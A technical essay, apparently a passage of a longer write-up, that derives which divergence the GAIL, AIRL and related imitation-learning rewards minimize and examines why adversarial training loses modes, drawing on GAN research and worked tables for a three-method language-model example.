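State-action pairs contain less information than trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove that any f-divergence between average state-action distributions is at most as large as the same divergence between trajectory distributions. For a language model, though, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The final pair contains the whole trace, so two policies with the same occupancy measure write the same traces equally often. We can therefore treat a complete trace as one action and keep p and q as trace probabilities, because the algebra is the same as for occupancy measures.

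### Three rewards and their objectives

Substituting the best D into the discriminator's objective gives

Σ p ln(p/(p + q)) + Σ q ln(q/(p + q)) = 2 JS − 2 ln 2

The policy is trained to lower this quantity. It directly affects only the second sum, so the matching reward is −ln(1 − D). Changing the policy also changes the best D, but D already maximizes the total, so a small shift in D has no first-order effect on the total. A small policy step that raises the average of −ln(1 − D) with D held fixed therefore lowers 2 JS at the same rate.

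The same reasoning works in reverse for any reward. With D fixed, a policy update follows the reward of each trace. It descends some objective F(q) if the derivative of F with respect to each trace's q equals minus that trace's reward, apart from a constant shared by all traces. (The constant has no effect because the probabilities sum to one.)

The second formula is the reward ln D. At the best discriminator, −ln D = ln((p + q)/p), which is the derivative of Σ (p + q) ln((p + q)/p), minus one. With m = (p + q)/2, the objective is

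2 KL(m ‖ expert) = KL(policy ‖ expert) − 2 JS

apart from a constant. AIRL uses the sum of both rewards, ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals ln(p/q). The corresponding objective is KL(policy ‖ expert), the reverse KL. The three results fit together, since adding 2 JS to the objective for ln D leaves reverse KL. *Probability Functional Descent* (2019) gives the GAN version of this result: summing the two standard generator losses amounts to minimizing reverse KL.

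*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) derives the same difference for ln D, with an extra term averaged over expert data that drops out when D is fixed. It calls the objective contradictory because one part pulls the two distributions together and the other, with its minus sign, pushes them apart. But the full difference equals twice a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches the expert.

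For the three imperfect policies in the distance problem, the objectives come to:

| Reward | Objective | Collapsed (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Spread (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Spread, more blending (0.30, 0.25, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 2 JS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| ln D | 2 KL(m ‖ expert) | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | KL(policy ‖ expert) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.39 |

The reward ln D favors the collapsed policy over the first spread policy by more than three to one, and switching to −ln(1 − D) reverses that ranking.

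In one respect, the ln D objective is even more mode-seeking than reverse KL. The expert makes up half of the mixture m, so a mode that the policy drops still has half its expert probability in m. Dropping geometry while otherwise keeping the expert's proportions raises this objective by 0.18 nats and reverse KL by 0.49. For a rare method, the increase is about three tenths of the increase in reverse KL. But both are infinite if the policy sometimes writes a trace that the expert never would.

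*Score-of-Mixture Training* (2025) connects the AIRL and ln D losses through a single loss, ln(τ + q/p), which equals the first at τ = 0 and the second at τ = 1. By the argument above, the loss at an intermediate τ compares the expert with a mixture in which the expert has a share of τ/(1 + τ). Raising τ from 0 to 1 therefore gradually reduces the penalty for missing a mode.

### What the policy is paid for

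The rewards for individual traces show where the difference comes from.

| Reward | Collapsed: algebra | Collapsed: geometry | Collapsed: blend | Spread: algebra | Spread: geometry | Spread: blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.48 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| ln D | −0.97 | −0.03 | −0.69 | −0.51 | −0.57 | −3.43 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −0.49 | 3.66 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.26 | −3.40 |

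The collapsed policy needs to produce more geometric traces. A geometric trace earns 3.21 more than an algebraic one under −ln(1 − D), but only 0.94 more under ln D, because ln D can't rise above zero however underused a method is. The spread policy needs to produce fewer blends. A blend earns 2.92 less than an algebraic trace under ln D, but only 0.88 less under −ln(1 − D), because that reward can't fall below zero however bad a trace is. AIRL's reward has neither of these limits.

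GAN researchers introduced ln D because of the lower limit. Early in training, nearly everything the generator makes is obviously fake. If D is 0.01 for one sample and 0.001 for another, −ln(1 − D) gives them almost the same reward, 0.01 and 0.001, whereas ln D gives −4.6 and −6.9, which is why the ln D version is called non-saturating. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) describes the same problem in terms of the divergence, noting that when the two distributions barely overlap, JS is already close to its maximum and a slightly better generator hardly lowers it.

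The non-saturating version is also the one most people ran. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the original GAN paper's published configurations used it, as did two other widely used codebases, and if only one of the two versions deserves to be called standard, "it should be the non-saturating version". The often-quoted theorem relating GANs to the JS divergence applies to the minimax version.

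### Small steps, and AIRL's way around them

These results hold for small policy updates. When the discriminator is trained against the collapsed policy, geometry earns the most under all three rewards. If the policy were trained to convergence with that discriminator fixed, it would write only geometric traces, and the next discriminator's reward would then favor algebra. Ho and Ermon limit each update with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which keeps the new policy close to the old one in KL.

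AIRL reduces this dependence by building the policy's probability into the discriminator. The discriminator's log-odds, ln D − ln(1 − D), equal f − ln q, where f is a learned function and q is computed directly from the policy. At the optimum the log-odds are ln(p/q), so f equals ln p. The policy then maximizes the average of f − ln q, with q changing as the policy does. That average is exactly minus the reverse KL, so any step that increases it reduces the reverse KL, however large the step.

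In a multi-step environment, f also contains a correction for the difference between the states that the expert and the policy visit, so the identity is no longer exact. But Arenz and Neumann prove that, with a perfect discriminator, any policy update that improves AIRL's objective also lowers the reverse KL, however large the update. They conclude that AIRL isn't really an adversarial method, and they dispute its original justification as a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

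Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half for every trace, so each of the three rewards is constant and can't train a second policy from scratch. AIRL's f can still train one because it equals ln p.

### Which way round the labels go

The original GAIL paper contains the expression log D, but there D is high for the learner. Ho and Ermon's discriminator maximizes the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's, and the policy treats log D as a cost to lower. When D is high for the expert instead, as it is here, that cost becomes ln(1 − D), and the reward is −ln(1 − D). The published algorithm therefore does follow JS. (Ho and Ermon define JS as the sum of the two KLs to the mixture, without the factor of one half, so their JS is the 2 JS above.)

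Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, label the expert's pairs as positive, so their D is high for the expert. They describe GAIL's policy as maximizing log D and say that this minimizes JS. With their labels, it minimizes 2 KL(m ‖ expert). They also observe that GAIL's reward only discourages the policy from doing things more often than the expert, which fits log D, since it is never above zero, rather than JS.

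Discriminator Actor Critic (DAC) extends GAIL by reusing old samples. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with DAC and reports that in practice DAC minimizes reverse KL, as AIRL does. A result for "GAIL" or one of its descendants can therefore come from any of the three rewards, and readers need the code or the exact formula to tell which.

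### Does GAIL cover modes or seek them?

According to Ke and colleagues, GAIL and behavior cloning both "often incorrectly interpolate" between an expert's modes because of their loss functions, and only reverse KL reliably selects a single mode. Ghasemipour and colleagues, by contrast, write that behavior cloning uses forward KL, whereas AIRL and GAIL use divergences with more mode-seeking behavior.

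This is partly because each group compares GAIL with a different divergence. JS can be both more mode-seeking than forward KL and more mode-covering than reverse KL, and Ke and colleagues add that it can behave either way. But the two papers also analyze different rewards. In the algorithm that Ke and colleagues derive for JS, the policy's reward is −ln(1 − D) plus a constant, so it follows JS. Ghasemipour and colleagues analyze GAIL with the reward ln D, which on the distance problem agrees with reverse KL by a wide margin.

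The three-action test by Ke and colleagues shows how much the reward matters. The expert plays only a and b, but in the main experiment the mixed policy plays each of them with probability 0.28 and c with probability 0.44.

| Objective | Always a | Mixture with c at 0.44 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.58 | mixture |
| JS | 0.216 | 0.184 | mixture |
| 2 KL(m ‖ expert), from the reward ln D | 0.26 | infinite | always a |
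| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite | always a |

Ke and colleagues computed the exact divergences for forward KL, JS and reverse KL. They did not include the objective for the reward ln D, but their definitions are enough to derive it. Using that reward would move GAIL from the mode-covering group to the mode-seeking group on their test.

The mixture's 0.44 is also only a little below one half, the point at which minimizing JS starts to select a pure policy. At 0.52, the mixture's JS rises to 0.227, and the pure policy has the lower JS. Ke and colleagues varied this number and found the same pattern, with JS falling between the two KLs, for which the selected policy hardly changes.

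On the three-by-three grid (control noise 0.14, transition noise 0.15), minimizing JS divergence produced the same interpolating policy as minimizing forward KL, while minimizing reverse KL produced a policy that kept to a single route.

Ke and colleagues then repeated both tests, training the policies by gradient steps on an estimated divergence instead of scoring them exactly. In the three-action test, a single number still controlled the probabilities of all three actions. The reverse KL version again settled on one mode, and the other two did not. These tests are the closest the paper comes to running GAIL on an expert with several modes, and they support the claim that JS interpolates, at least in tiny problems with a restricted policy.

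Without the restriction, every objective in the table would select the expert's own behavior, half a and half b. Arenz and Neumann point out that robot policies are often Gaussian in each state, so the choice of divergence has a large effect. The policies that Ghasemipour and colleagues trained are also Gaussian, squashed to fit the robot's range of motion. A language model's next-token distribution has no such restriction.

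JS can favor either a collapsed policy or a blended one, so the common claim that GAIL collapses onto one mode because of its divergence is wrong, or at best incomplete, for GAIL as Ho and Ermon defined it. The claim is much more plausible for the ln D version, provided the policy can't match the expert exactly. Neither paper tested it directly, since Ke and colleagues never ran the ln D reward and Ghasemipour and colleagues left GAIL out of their main comparison.

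GAIL's full objective also contains an entropy bonus, which should help preserve variety. Ho and Ermon set it to zero for all their tasks except one, a simulated reaching arm.

### Cloning, AIRL and a forward KL version of AIRL

Ghasemipour and colleagues considered two hypotheses for why adversarial methods usually beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. One is that matching the expert's states matters more than matching its actions in the states it visited. The other is that mode-seeking is better than mode-covering, because a policy that stays close to what the expert does produces better trajectories.

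To separate the two, they needed an adversarial method that matches states but uses forward KL. They called it FAIRL. Its objective splits into two parts:

KL(expert's state-action pairs ‖ policy's) = KL(expert's states ‖ policy's states) + the cloning objective

If FAIRL did as well as AIRL, the direction of the KL could not be the main reason for the gain over cloning.

They tested the methods on four simulated robots. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. The learners saw 4, 16 or 32 expert trajectories, with only every twentieth step kept. DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, served as a reference. The table gives average returns over three runs when the learner takes its most likely action.

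| Method and number of demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL, 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL, 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning, 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL, 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL, 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

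The gap between AIRL and FAIRL is much smaller than the gap between either one and cloning. When the learners sampled their actions instead, FAIRL had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, although Ghasemipour and colleagues note that with enough tuning either method can beat the other. They conclude that the gain over cloning comes from matching the states the expert visits.

DAgger's results support the same conclusion. It uses the cloning loss, which is forward KL on actions, but on the learner's own states, and it does about as well as the adversarial methods. However, it also received far more help, since the expert labeled 8,000 new steps after each of 200 rounds, or 1.6 million in all. The cloning baseline may also be unusually weak, because Ho and Ermon reported satisfactory results for cloning on the same four kinds of robot once it had enough data.

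A subtler problem is whether FAIRL really follows forward KL. The standard adversarial reward for forward KL is p/q, which Ke and colleagues' forward KL algorithm uses. This is the right reward for a policy update, which holds D fixed, because the derivative of Σ p ln(p/q) with respect to q is −p/q. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected it because its average over the policy's samples is always Σ q(p/q) = Σ p = 1, which seems to leave nothing to learn from, but that calculation lets p/q change with the policy.

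FAIRL's reward is −(p/q) ln(p/q) instead. Its average over the policy's samples is minus the forward KL, as intended, but the gradient with D fixed differs from the gradient of that objective. For the first spread policy in the distance problem, the reward is −0.61 for algebra, −0.34 for geometry and +0.11 for the blend. An update would therefore make the policy write more blends, although it already writes thirty times as many as the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that the reward has an odd shape and is strongly negative for whatever the expert does more often than the policy. They interpret it as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inward.

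FAIRL clearly worked on the four robots, with clipped discriminator outputs and separate tuning. The team searched reward scales from 64 to 256 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL, and found AIRL less sensitive to its settings on Ant. But FAIRL's success is not clean evidence about forward KL. The experiment supports the broader conclusion that two very different rewards, both computed on states the learner reached itself, gave similar results and far outperformed cloning.

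For language models, the part of that conclusion about training on the policy's own samples applies better than the part about matching states. A state in text is a prefix, and the forward KL between the expert's and the policy's distributions over prefixes is the sum of the next-token divergences at earlier positions. FAIRL's objective would therefore be ordinary supervised fine-tuning with extra weight on early tokens.

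The second hypothesis was that mode-seeking is an advantage. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that their results neither support nor reject it, and that a proper test would need experts with several modes. In their robot experiments, Ke and colleagues also used experts that came from reinforcement learning and had a single mode. Their reverse KL method reached higher returns than JS on three robots and similar returns on three others. They had to mix some of the task's true reward into training to keep both methods from getting stuck.

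Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that a reverse KL objective can reproduce a complicated distribution. They set a target distribution of positions for a simulated point, shaped like an infinity sign, and a policy trained with a reverse KL version of their method learned to cover the shape. But one episode is long enough to trace the whole curve, so the policy never had to choose between modes. They warn that a policy may have great difficulty discovering all the modes of a target when those modes are disconnected.

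## Why adversarial training loses modes in practice

The reward derivations for GAIL and AIRL assume an optimal discriminator and small, exact policy updates. Training in practice meets neither assumption, and the resulting errors can make the policy lose a mode, whichever divergence the reward is meant to minimize.

### Modes the policy rarely samples

A discriminator trained against the collapsed policy scores geometric traces far higher than any others. The policy can get that score only by writing a geometric trace, which it does once in a hundred attempts. A group of 8 samples contains no geometric trace 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time, and in 85% of groups all eight traces are algebraic. Policy-gradient methods usually compare each trace's reward with the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from a group of equally scored traces.

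Averaged over many groups, the update still moves the model in the right direction, because the rare geometric trace earns a large reward when it is sampled. But training has to last long enough to sample one. If geometric traces have a probability of 1%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 300 samples. If their probability has already fallen to one in a million, it takes about 3 million.

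Behavior cloning avoids this problem because it trains the policy on the expert's recordings. About 39% of them use geometry, no matter how rarely the policy uses it. In the adversarial loop, only the discriminator trains on the recordings.

Image generators have an advantage here. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares training a GAN generator to reinforcement learning, but points out that the generator receives the gradient of its reward as well as the reward itself, so it can learn how to change an image to raise the score. A robot's policy can't do this in GAIL, which treats the environment as a black box, and neither can a policy that samples discrete tokens. Ho and Ermon say that GAIL explores randomly to find which actions bring it closer to the expert. They suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. This would also help with variety if the clone still has all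 the modes.

### Cycling between modes

Suppose the policy trains against a frozen discriminator until it puts 98% of its probability on the highest-scoring kind of trace and 1% on each of the others. The discriminator then retrains, and the process repeats.

| Round | Policy: algebra, geometry, blend | D for algebra | D for geometry | D for blend | Where the policy goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
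| 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.975 | 0.50 | geometry |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.50 | algebra |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.975 | 0.50 | geometry |

The JS divergence keeps alternating between 0.138 and 0.252. Stopping the run therefore gives a policy with one method, and the round determines which one. However, the average of the two policies is 49.5% algebra and 49.5% geometry, which is fairly close to the expert.

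Goodfellow explains mode loss by the order in which the two networks are optimized. In the theory, the discriminator is fully optimized against each generator, so the best generator is one that reproduces the data. If the generator is instead fully optimized against a fixed discriminator, the best generator produces only the single output with the highest score. Training both at once by gradient descent doesn't clearly favor either order, but Goodfellow writes that it often behaves like the second. In the tutorial's example, a generator trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians produced one mode at a time, switching to another as the discriminator learned to reject each one.

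Smaller steps prevent the jumps in the table, but two learners can still circle an equilibrium without reaching it. In one of the tutorial's exercises, one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. When both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step, so they spiral slowly outward. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a similarly minimal GAN with the non-saturating loss, which corresponds to the reward ln D. Simultaneous gradient descent did not converge even when it started near the equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely small steps it did converge, but the distance shrank only as 1/√t, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

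*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) reports that GAIL's training curves on simulated robots also oscillate and fail to match the expert consistently. These swings in average return show that the policy and discriminator often fail to settle, but they don't prove that the policy is cycling between modes.

One remedy, used in unrolled GANs, is to compute several future discriminator updates and account for them when updating the generator. Goodfellow reports that ten or fewer such steps noticeably reduced the loss of modes. Another remedy is to train the discriminator on samples from earlier rounds as well. In the example, a discriminator trained on both policies would give algebra 0.55 and geometry 0.44, so the policy would gain much less by switching.

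### What a limited discriminator misses

Suppose the discriminator can distinguish valid solutions from blends but can't distinguish algebra from geometry. The expert and the collapsed policy both produce valid solutions 99% of the time, so this discriminator's optimal output is 0.5 for every trace. Each of the three rewards is then constant, which gives the policy no signal to recover the method it lost. The estimated JS divergence is zero, although the true value is 0.138.

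A discriminator can more easily detect generated samples that are too much alike if it processes several samples together. For this, Goodfellow recommends minibatch features, which measure how close each sample is to the others in its batch.

A discriminator that is given only fragments can also encourage a policy to blend modes. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained policies on recordings of people in a driving simulator who passed another car on the left or on the right. The GAIL policy learned to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to the left once it was ahead. They attribute this to a discriminator that scores single state-action pairs, so the policy had to match most of the pairs but no complete drive. A discriminator that scores each reasoning step in isolation would have the same limitation, unlike one that scores a whole chain of thought.

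Training the discriminator for longer can make the generator's gradient very small or noisy. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze image generators after 1, 10 and 25 epochs and trained a new discriminator against each. The discriminators reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. Under the minimax loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. Under the ln D loss, the gradient grew larger and noisier, and generator updates that used it made the images visibly worse.

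### The entropy bonus

GAIL subtracts λ times the policy's entropy from the quantity it minimizes, and this entropy bonus could counteract all of the problems above. It can help even when a group of samples contains no geometry solutions, because the entropy of a next-token distribution depends on every token's probability, including those of tokens the policy didn't sample.

The entropy bonus is often too small to matter. Ho and Ermon used it on only one task, the simulated reaching arm, with λ = 0.001. It slightly improved task performance there, but they did not measure variety. In the distance problem, a bonus of that size pushes the collapsed policy toward geometry about 1/700 as hard as the exact average gradient of the reward −ln(1 − D) does. Li and colleagues' driving policies are Gaussians with a fixed width, so their entropy is constant and the bonus has no effect.

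A large bonus distorts the result. For an objective of reverse KL minus λ times the entropy, the optimal policy is

q ∝ p^(1/(1 + λ))

With λ = 1, the best policy for the distance problem writes algebra 52% of the time, geometry 42% and the blend 7%, whereas the expert writes the blend 1% of the time. The entropy bonus rewards improbable solutions whether or not they are valid. Luo and colleagues prove that in GAIL with the entropy term, the expert's policy is not an equilibrium of training, so a policy that reached it would drift away. Setting λ to zero restores the equilibrium. They prefer to keep the term, because it helps exploration and prevents overfitting, and to add a correction that pulls training back toward the expert.

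In text, much of the entropy comes from wording. A policy with an average uncertainty of 0.1 nats per token has 50 nats of entropy over a 500-token trace, while an even choice between two methods adds at most 0.69 nats. A language model can therefore get most of the entropy bonus by rephrasing the same algebra.

### The debate over GANs

All of these problems can occur under any divergence. Goodfellow went further and concluded that the choice of divergence does not explain mode collapse in GANs, although people commonly blamed JS. The tutorial gives two pieces of evidence:

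- GANs trained to minimize forward KL with the *f-GAN* method still produced only a few modes.
- GANs often produce fewer modes than the network has room for, whereas even reverse KL favors covering as many modes as the model can.

Goodfellow therefore attributed the collapse to a defect in the training procedure.

The first observation looks odd, since forward KL is infinite when a mode is missing, but the sampling calculation suggests an explanation. The adversarial reward for forward KL is p/q, which under the collapsed policy is 39 for geometry and 0.61 for algebra. The policy receives the reward of 39 only when it writes a geometric trace. If it never writes one, it never receives that reward, even though the divergence is infinite. Goodfellow notes a related problem with this version of the loss, in which a very small number of samples dominate the gradient.

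Arjovsky and Bottou reached a different conclusion. They proved that the ln D loss has the same gradient as reverse KL minus 2 JS, the objective derived earlier for the reward ln D. This objective penalizes dropped modes only weakly, which they took as an explanation of why GANs produce good images with little variety.

That objective is mode-seeking, but this doesn't answer Goodfellow's second point, because a network that can represent every mode still minimizes the objective by keeping them all. Another of their theorems also limits the explanation. If real and generated images lie on thin surfaces in pixel space that don't line up, which they consider typical, then both KLs are infinite and JS is at its maximum, however similar the images look, so the exact divergence can't favor a collapsed generator over a varied one.

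*Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon et al.) calls the same objective softened reverse KL and tests whether training really minimizes it. Half the data came from a narrow Gaussian at 0 (standard deviation 0.3) and half from a wide one at 2 (standard deviation 1), while the generator was a single Gaussian. Only the generator's loss varied between experiments. The minimax loss led to approximately the best fit under JS, and the ln D loss to the best fit under softened reverse KL. When the generator is too simple to match the data and training is stable, the divergence does determine which fit the generator reaches.

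Shannon and colleagues also weaken Goodfellow's first piece of evidence. The f-GAN paper suggests a non-saturating variant for every divergence, and they show that this variant changes which divergence the generator minimizes. For forward KL, the variant replaces the reward p/q with ln(p/q), which is AIRL's reward, so the generator minimizes reverse KL instead. If the models that Goodfellow cites used the variant, the lack of variety in their samples is evidence about reverse KL.

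The ln D loss doesn't always lead to collapse either. Shannon and colleagues examined the discriminator's scores for StyleGAN, an image generator trained with this loss and a gradient penalty. If the generator had dropped a mode, a group of real images should have had extreme scores. They found no such group, though a discriminator that can't detect a missing mode would give the same result.

*Many Paths to Equilibrium*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, challenges the view that GAN training minimizes a divergence by showing that GANs learn in cases where that view predicts failure. In one example, two Gaussians lie so far apart that the gradient of the JS divergence is tiny, but the ln D loss still gives the generator a large gradient. Shannon and colleagues reply that this large gradient is the gradient of softened reverse KL, so the example is evidence only against the view that GAN training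 minimizes JS.

Goodfellow's second point still seems to hold, but Arjovsky and Bottou are right that the usual loss does little to bring back a lost mode. Sampling, cycling or a weak discriminator can remove a mode that the policy has the capacity to represent. The divergence then determines how strongly the exact objective favors restoring that mode, which under ln D is hardly at all for a rare method.

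### Tying a latent code to behavior

InfoGAIL addresses the problem by giving the policy an extra input, a latent code c. At the start of each attempt, the algorithm draws a code at random, say 1 or 2, and keeps it fixed until the end. A second network, Q, tries to guess the code from what the policy does, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is good. The bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behavior, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

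average of ln Q(c | behavior) + entropy of c ≤ mutual information

With two equally likely codes, the entropy of c is ln 2, or 0.69. If the policy ignores its code and always uses algebra, Q can do no better than assign each code a probability of ½, and the two terms cancel. If code 1 always leads to algebra and code 2 to geometry, Q can identify the code every time, and the bonus reaches its maximum of 0.69. Each behavior must still resemble the expert's to earn the discriminator's reward. Together, the two rewards favor a policy that uses a different expert behavior for each code.

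The bonus doesn't specify what the difference should be, so a language model could in principle earn it by starting algebraic solutions with "Let" under one code and "Suppose" under the other.

InfoGAIL also requires someone to choose the number of codes and how often each occurs. Li and colleagues assume that these frequencies are known before training. If they are wrong, the imitation reward and the mutual information bonus conflict. Suppose the expert uses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10%, but the two codes are equally likely. To match the expert, code 1 could always lead to algebra, while code 2 leads to algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20%. The mutual information is then only 0.07 nats, so the bonus pushes the policy to use geometry far more often than the expert does.

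*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends InfoGAIL to demonstrations in which some modes are more common than others. It learns the frequency of each code during training and uses labels on 0.5% to 2% of the demonstrations to tie each code to a particular behavior. It still requires setting the number of modes beforehand and labeling a few examples of each.

### Imitation experiments with several modes

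Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a point moving in a plane, with expert demonstrations of three kinds of circular path. GAIL drew circles but didn't separate the three kinds, which they describe as learning an average policy. InfoGAIL reproduced all three. Both methods used the same network and received a code with three possible values as input, so a smaller network can't explain GAIL's failure. Only InfoGAIL rewarded the policy for using the code.

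In the driving simulator, InfoGAIL learned from 80 recordings per task. It recovered both ways of passing a car and both ways of taking a turn (inside or outside lane), with only a few exceptions. For passing, Q assigned 82% of the expert's state-action pairs to the correct side without seeing labels. These experiments used a Wasserstein loss, which differs from all three GAIL and AIRL rewards, so they provide little evidence about JS itself.

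Fu, Tang and colleagues repeated the path experiment with four types of circle, two common and two rare. They also used four simulated robots. Their main measure is normalized mutual information, which is 1 when each code corresponds to exactly one behavior and 0 when codes and behaviors are unrelated.

| Task | Modes | GAIL | InfoGAIL | Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular paths | 4 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
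| Reacher (arm reaching for targets) | 6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Pusher (arm pushing an object) | 6 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Walker-2D | 3 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

This measure is unfair to GAIL, because a policy that produced every mode would still score close to zero if its behavior didn't depend on its code. The arm's behavior on Reacher is more direct evidence. Fu, Tang and colleagues report that GAIL and InfoGAIL reached only a few of the six targets, and that some methods had a lower average reward than a random policy because they had learned just one or two targets. Ess-InfoGAIL's score fell fairly little as the data became more imbalanced, from 0.70 when the most common target had 20 times as many demonstrations as the rarest to 0.63 when it had up to 200 times as many.

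GAIL can collapse even when the modes are equally common. In *Distributional Cloning for Stabilized Imitation Learning via ADMM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a Reacher task with four targets. The expert visited the targets about equally often, but GAIL mostly went to one of them.

In *DPAIL*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly policies spread over two to eight modes. They recorded which mode each episode's behavior matched best and computed the entropy of those matches. A policy that always uses the same mode scores zero, and one that spreads evenly over M modes scores ln M. They report task performance separately because a policy can do well on these tasks with a single mode. Each cell gives performance first and entropy second, averaged over five training runs.

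| Task | Modes | Highest possible entropy | GAIL | InfoGAIL | Cloned diffusion policy | DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.33 | 1.01, 0.58 | 1.02, 0.61 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.41 |
| Medium maze | 3 | 1.10 | 0.76, 0.12 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.91 |
| Large maze | 5 | 1.61 | 0.94, 0.10 | 0.74, 1.05 | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.04 |
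| Ant | 4 | 1.39 | 0.01, 1.19 | 0.03, 1.04 | 0.48, 1.22 | 0.56, 1.21 |
| AntGoal | 8 | 2.08 | 0.57, 1.51 | 0.48, 1.78 | 0.22, 1.52 | 0.67, 1.73 |

The HalfCheetah result is the clearest case of mode collapse. The experts ran forward in half the demonstrations and backward in the other half. Every policy GAIL trained ran almost as well as the experts, but always in the same direction. InfoGAIL recovered some of the variety but ran worse. GAIL's high entropy on Ant is misleading because training failed and the robot moved almost at random.

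Choi and colleagues describe GAIL with the reward −ln(1 − D), which follows the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If their code also used this reward, GAIL collapsed in their experiment without a mode-seeking reward like ln D. But their GAIL policy was a single Gaussian in each state, so limited capacity may have contributed to the collapse. Capacity probably doesn't fully explain it, because a Gaussian policy trained by behavioral cloning had an entropy of 0.23 on HalfCheetah, although it performed much worse.

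DPAIL differs from GAIL in two ways. Its policy is a diffusion model, which generates a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct options. It also has no separate discriminator network. Instead, it computes D from the new and old policies' probabilities for the same behavior:

D = q_new/(q_new + q_old)

Training D to recognize the expert's behavior directly raises the new policy's probability of that behavior. The policy's loss therefore includes the recordings, as in cloning, so the policy doesn't have to sample a mode before it can learn it.

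The other methods in the comparison help separate these two changes. DRAIL, which uses a diffusion model as the discriminator but keeps a Gaussian policy trained by reinforcement learning, had an entropy of only 0.02 on HalfCheetah, so a more powerful discriminator was not enough. ASAF, which computes D in the same way as DPAIL but has a Gaussian policy, had an entropy of 0.33 and a performance of only 0.62. Plain cloning with a diffusion policy came close to DPAIL on both measures without any adversarial training. Most of DPAIL's variety on this task seems to come from training an expressive policy directly on the expert's behavior. Choi and colleagues did not train a diffusion policy with GAIL's usual reinforcement learning update, so their results don't show whether an expressive policy would have kept both directions while learning only from its own samples.

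## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: forward KL through a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain an expert's behavior, but too many rewards fit. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the highest-entropy distribution over behaviors that matches the expert on measurable features.

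Their method minimizes forward KL, as behavior cloning does, but it adjusts a reward, as adversarial imitation does. In theory it should therefore cover modes, but in practice that depends on what the reward can distinguish, which model training starts from, and how well the policy is trained against the reward.

### From average features to an exponential

Features are numbers that describe a trace, such as the miles of highway and the number of left turns in a taxi route. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Ziebart and colleagues require the learned distribution to match the expert's average features.

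Many distributions match the expert's feature averages. In the distance problem, the expert chooses algebra with probability 0.60, geometry with 0.39 and the blend with 0.01. If the only feature f is 1 for a valid solution and 0 otherwise, the expert's average is 0.99. The collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has the same average, so feature matching alone can't rule it out. Ziebart and colleagues therefore pick the matching distribution with the highest entropy.

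That is a constrained maximization. We maximize −Σ q ln q, subject to Σ q f = F, where F is the expert's average, and Σ q = 1. Setting the derivative for each trace to zero gives

−ln q − 1 + θf + c = 0

and therefore

q = exp(θf)/Z, with Z = Σ exp(θf)

The multiplier θ acts as the reward weight, and θf is the reward. Traces with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trace e times as likely.

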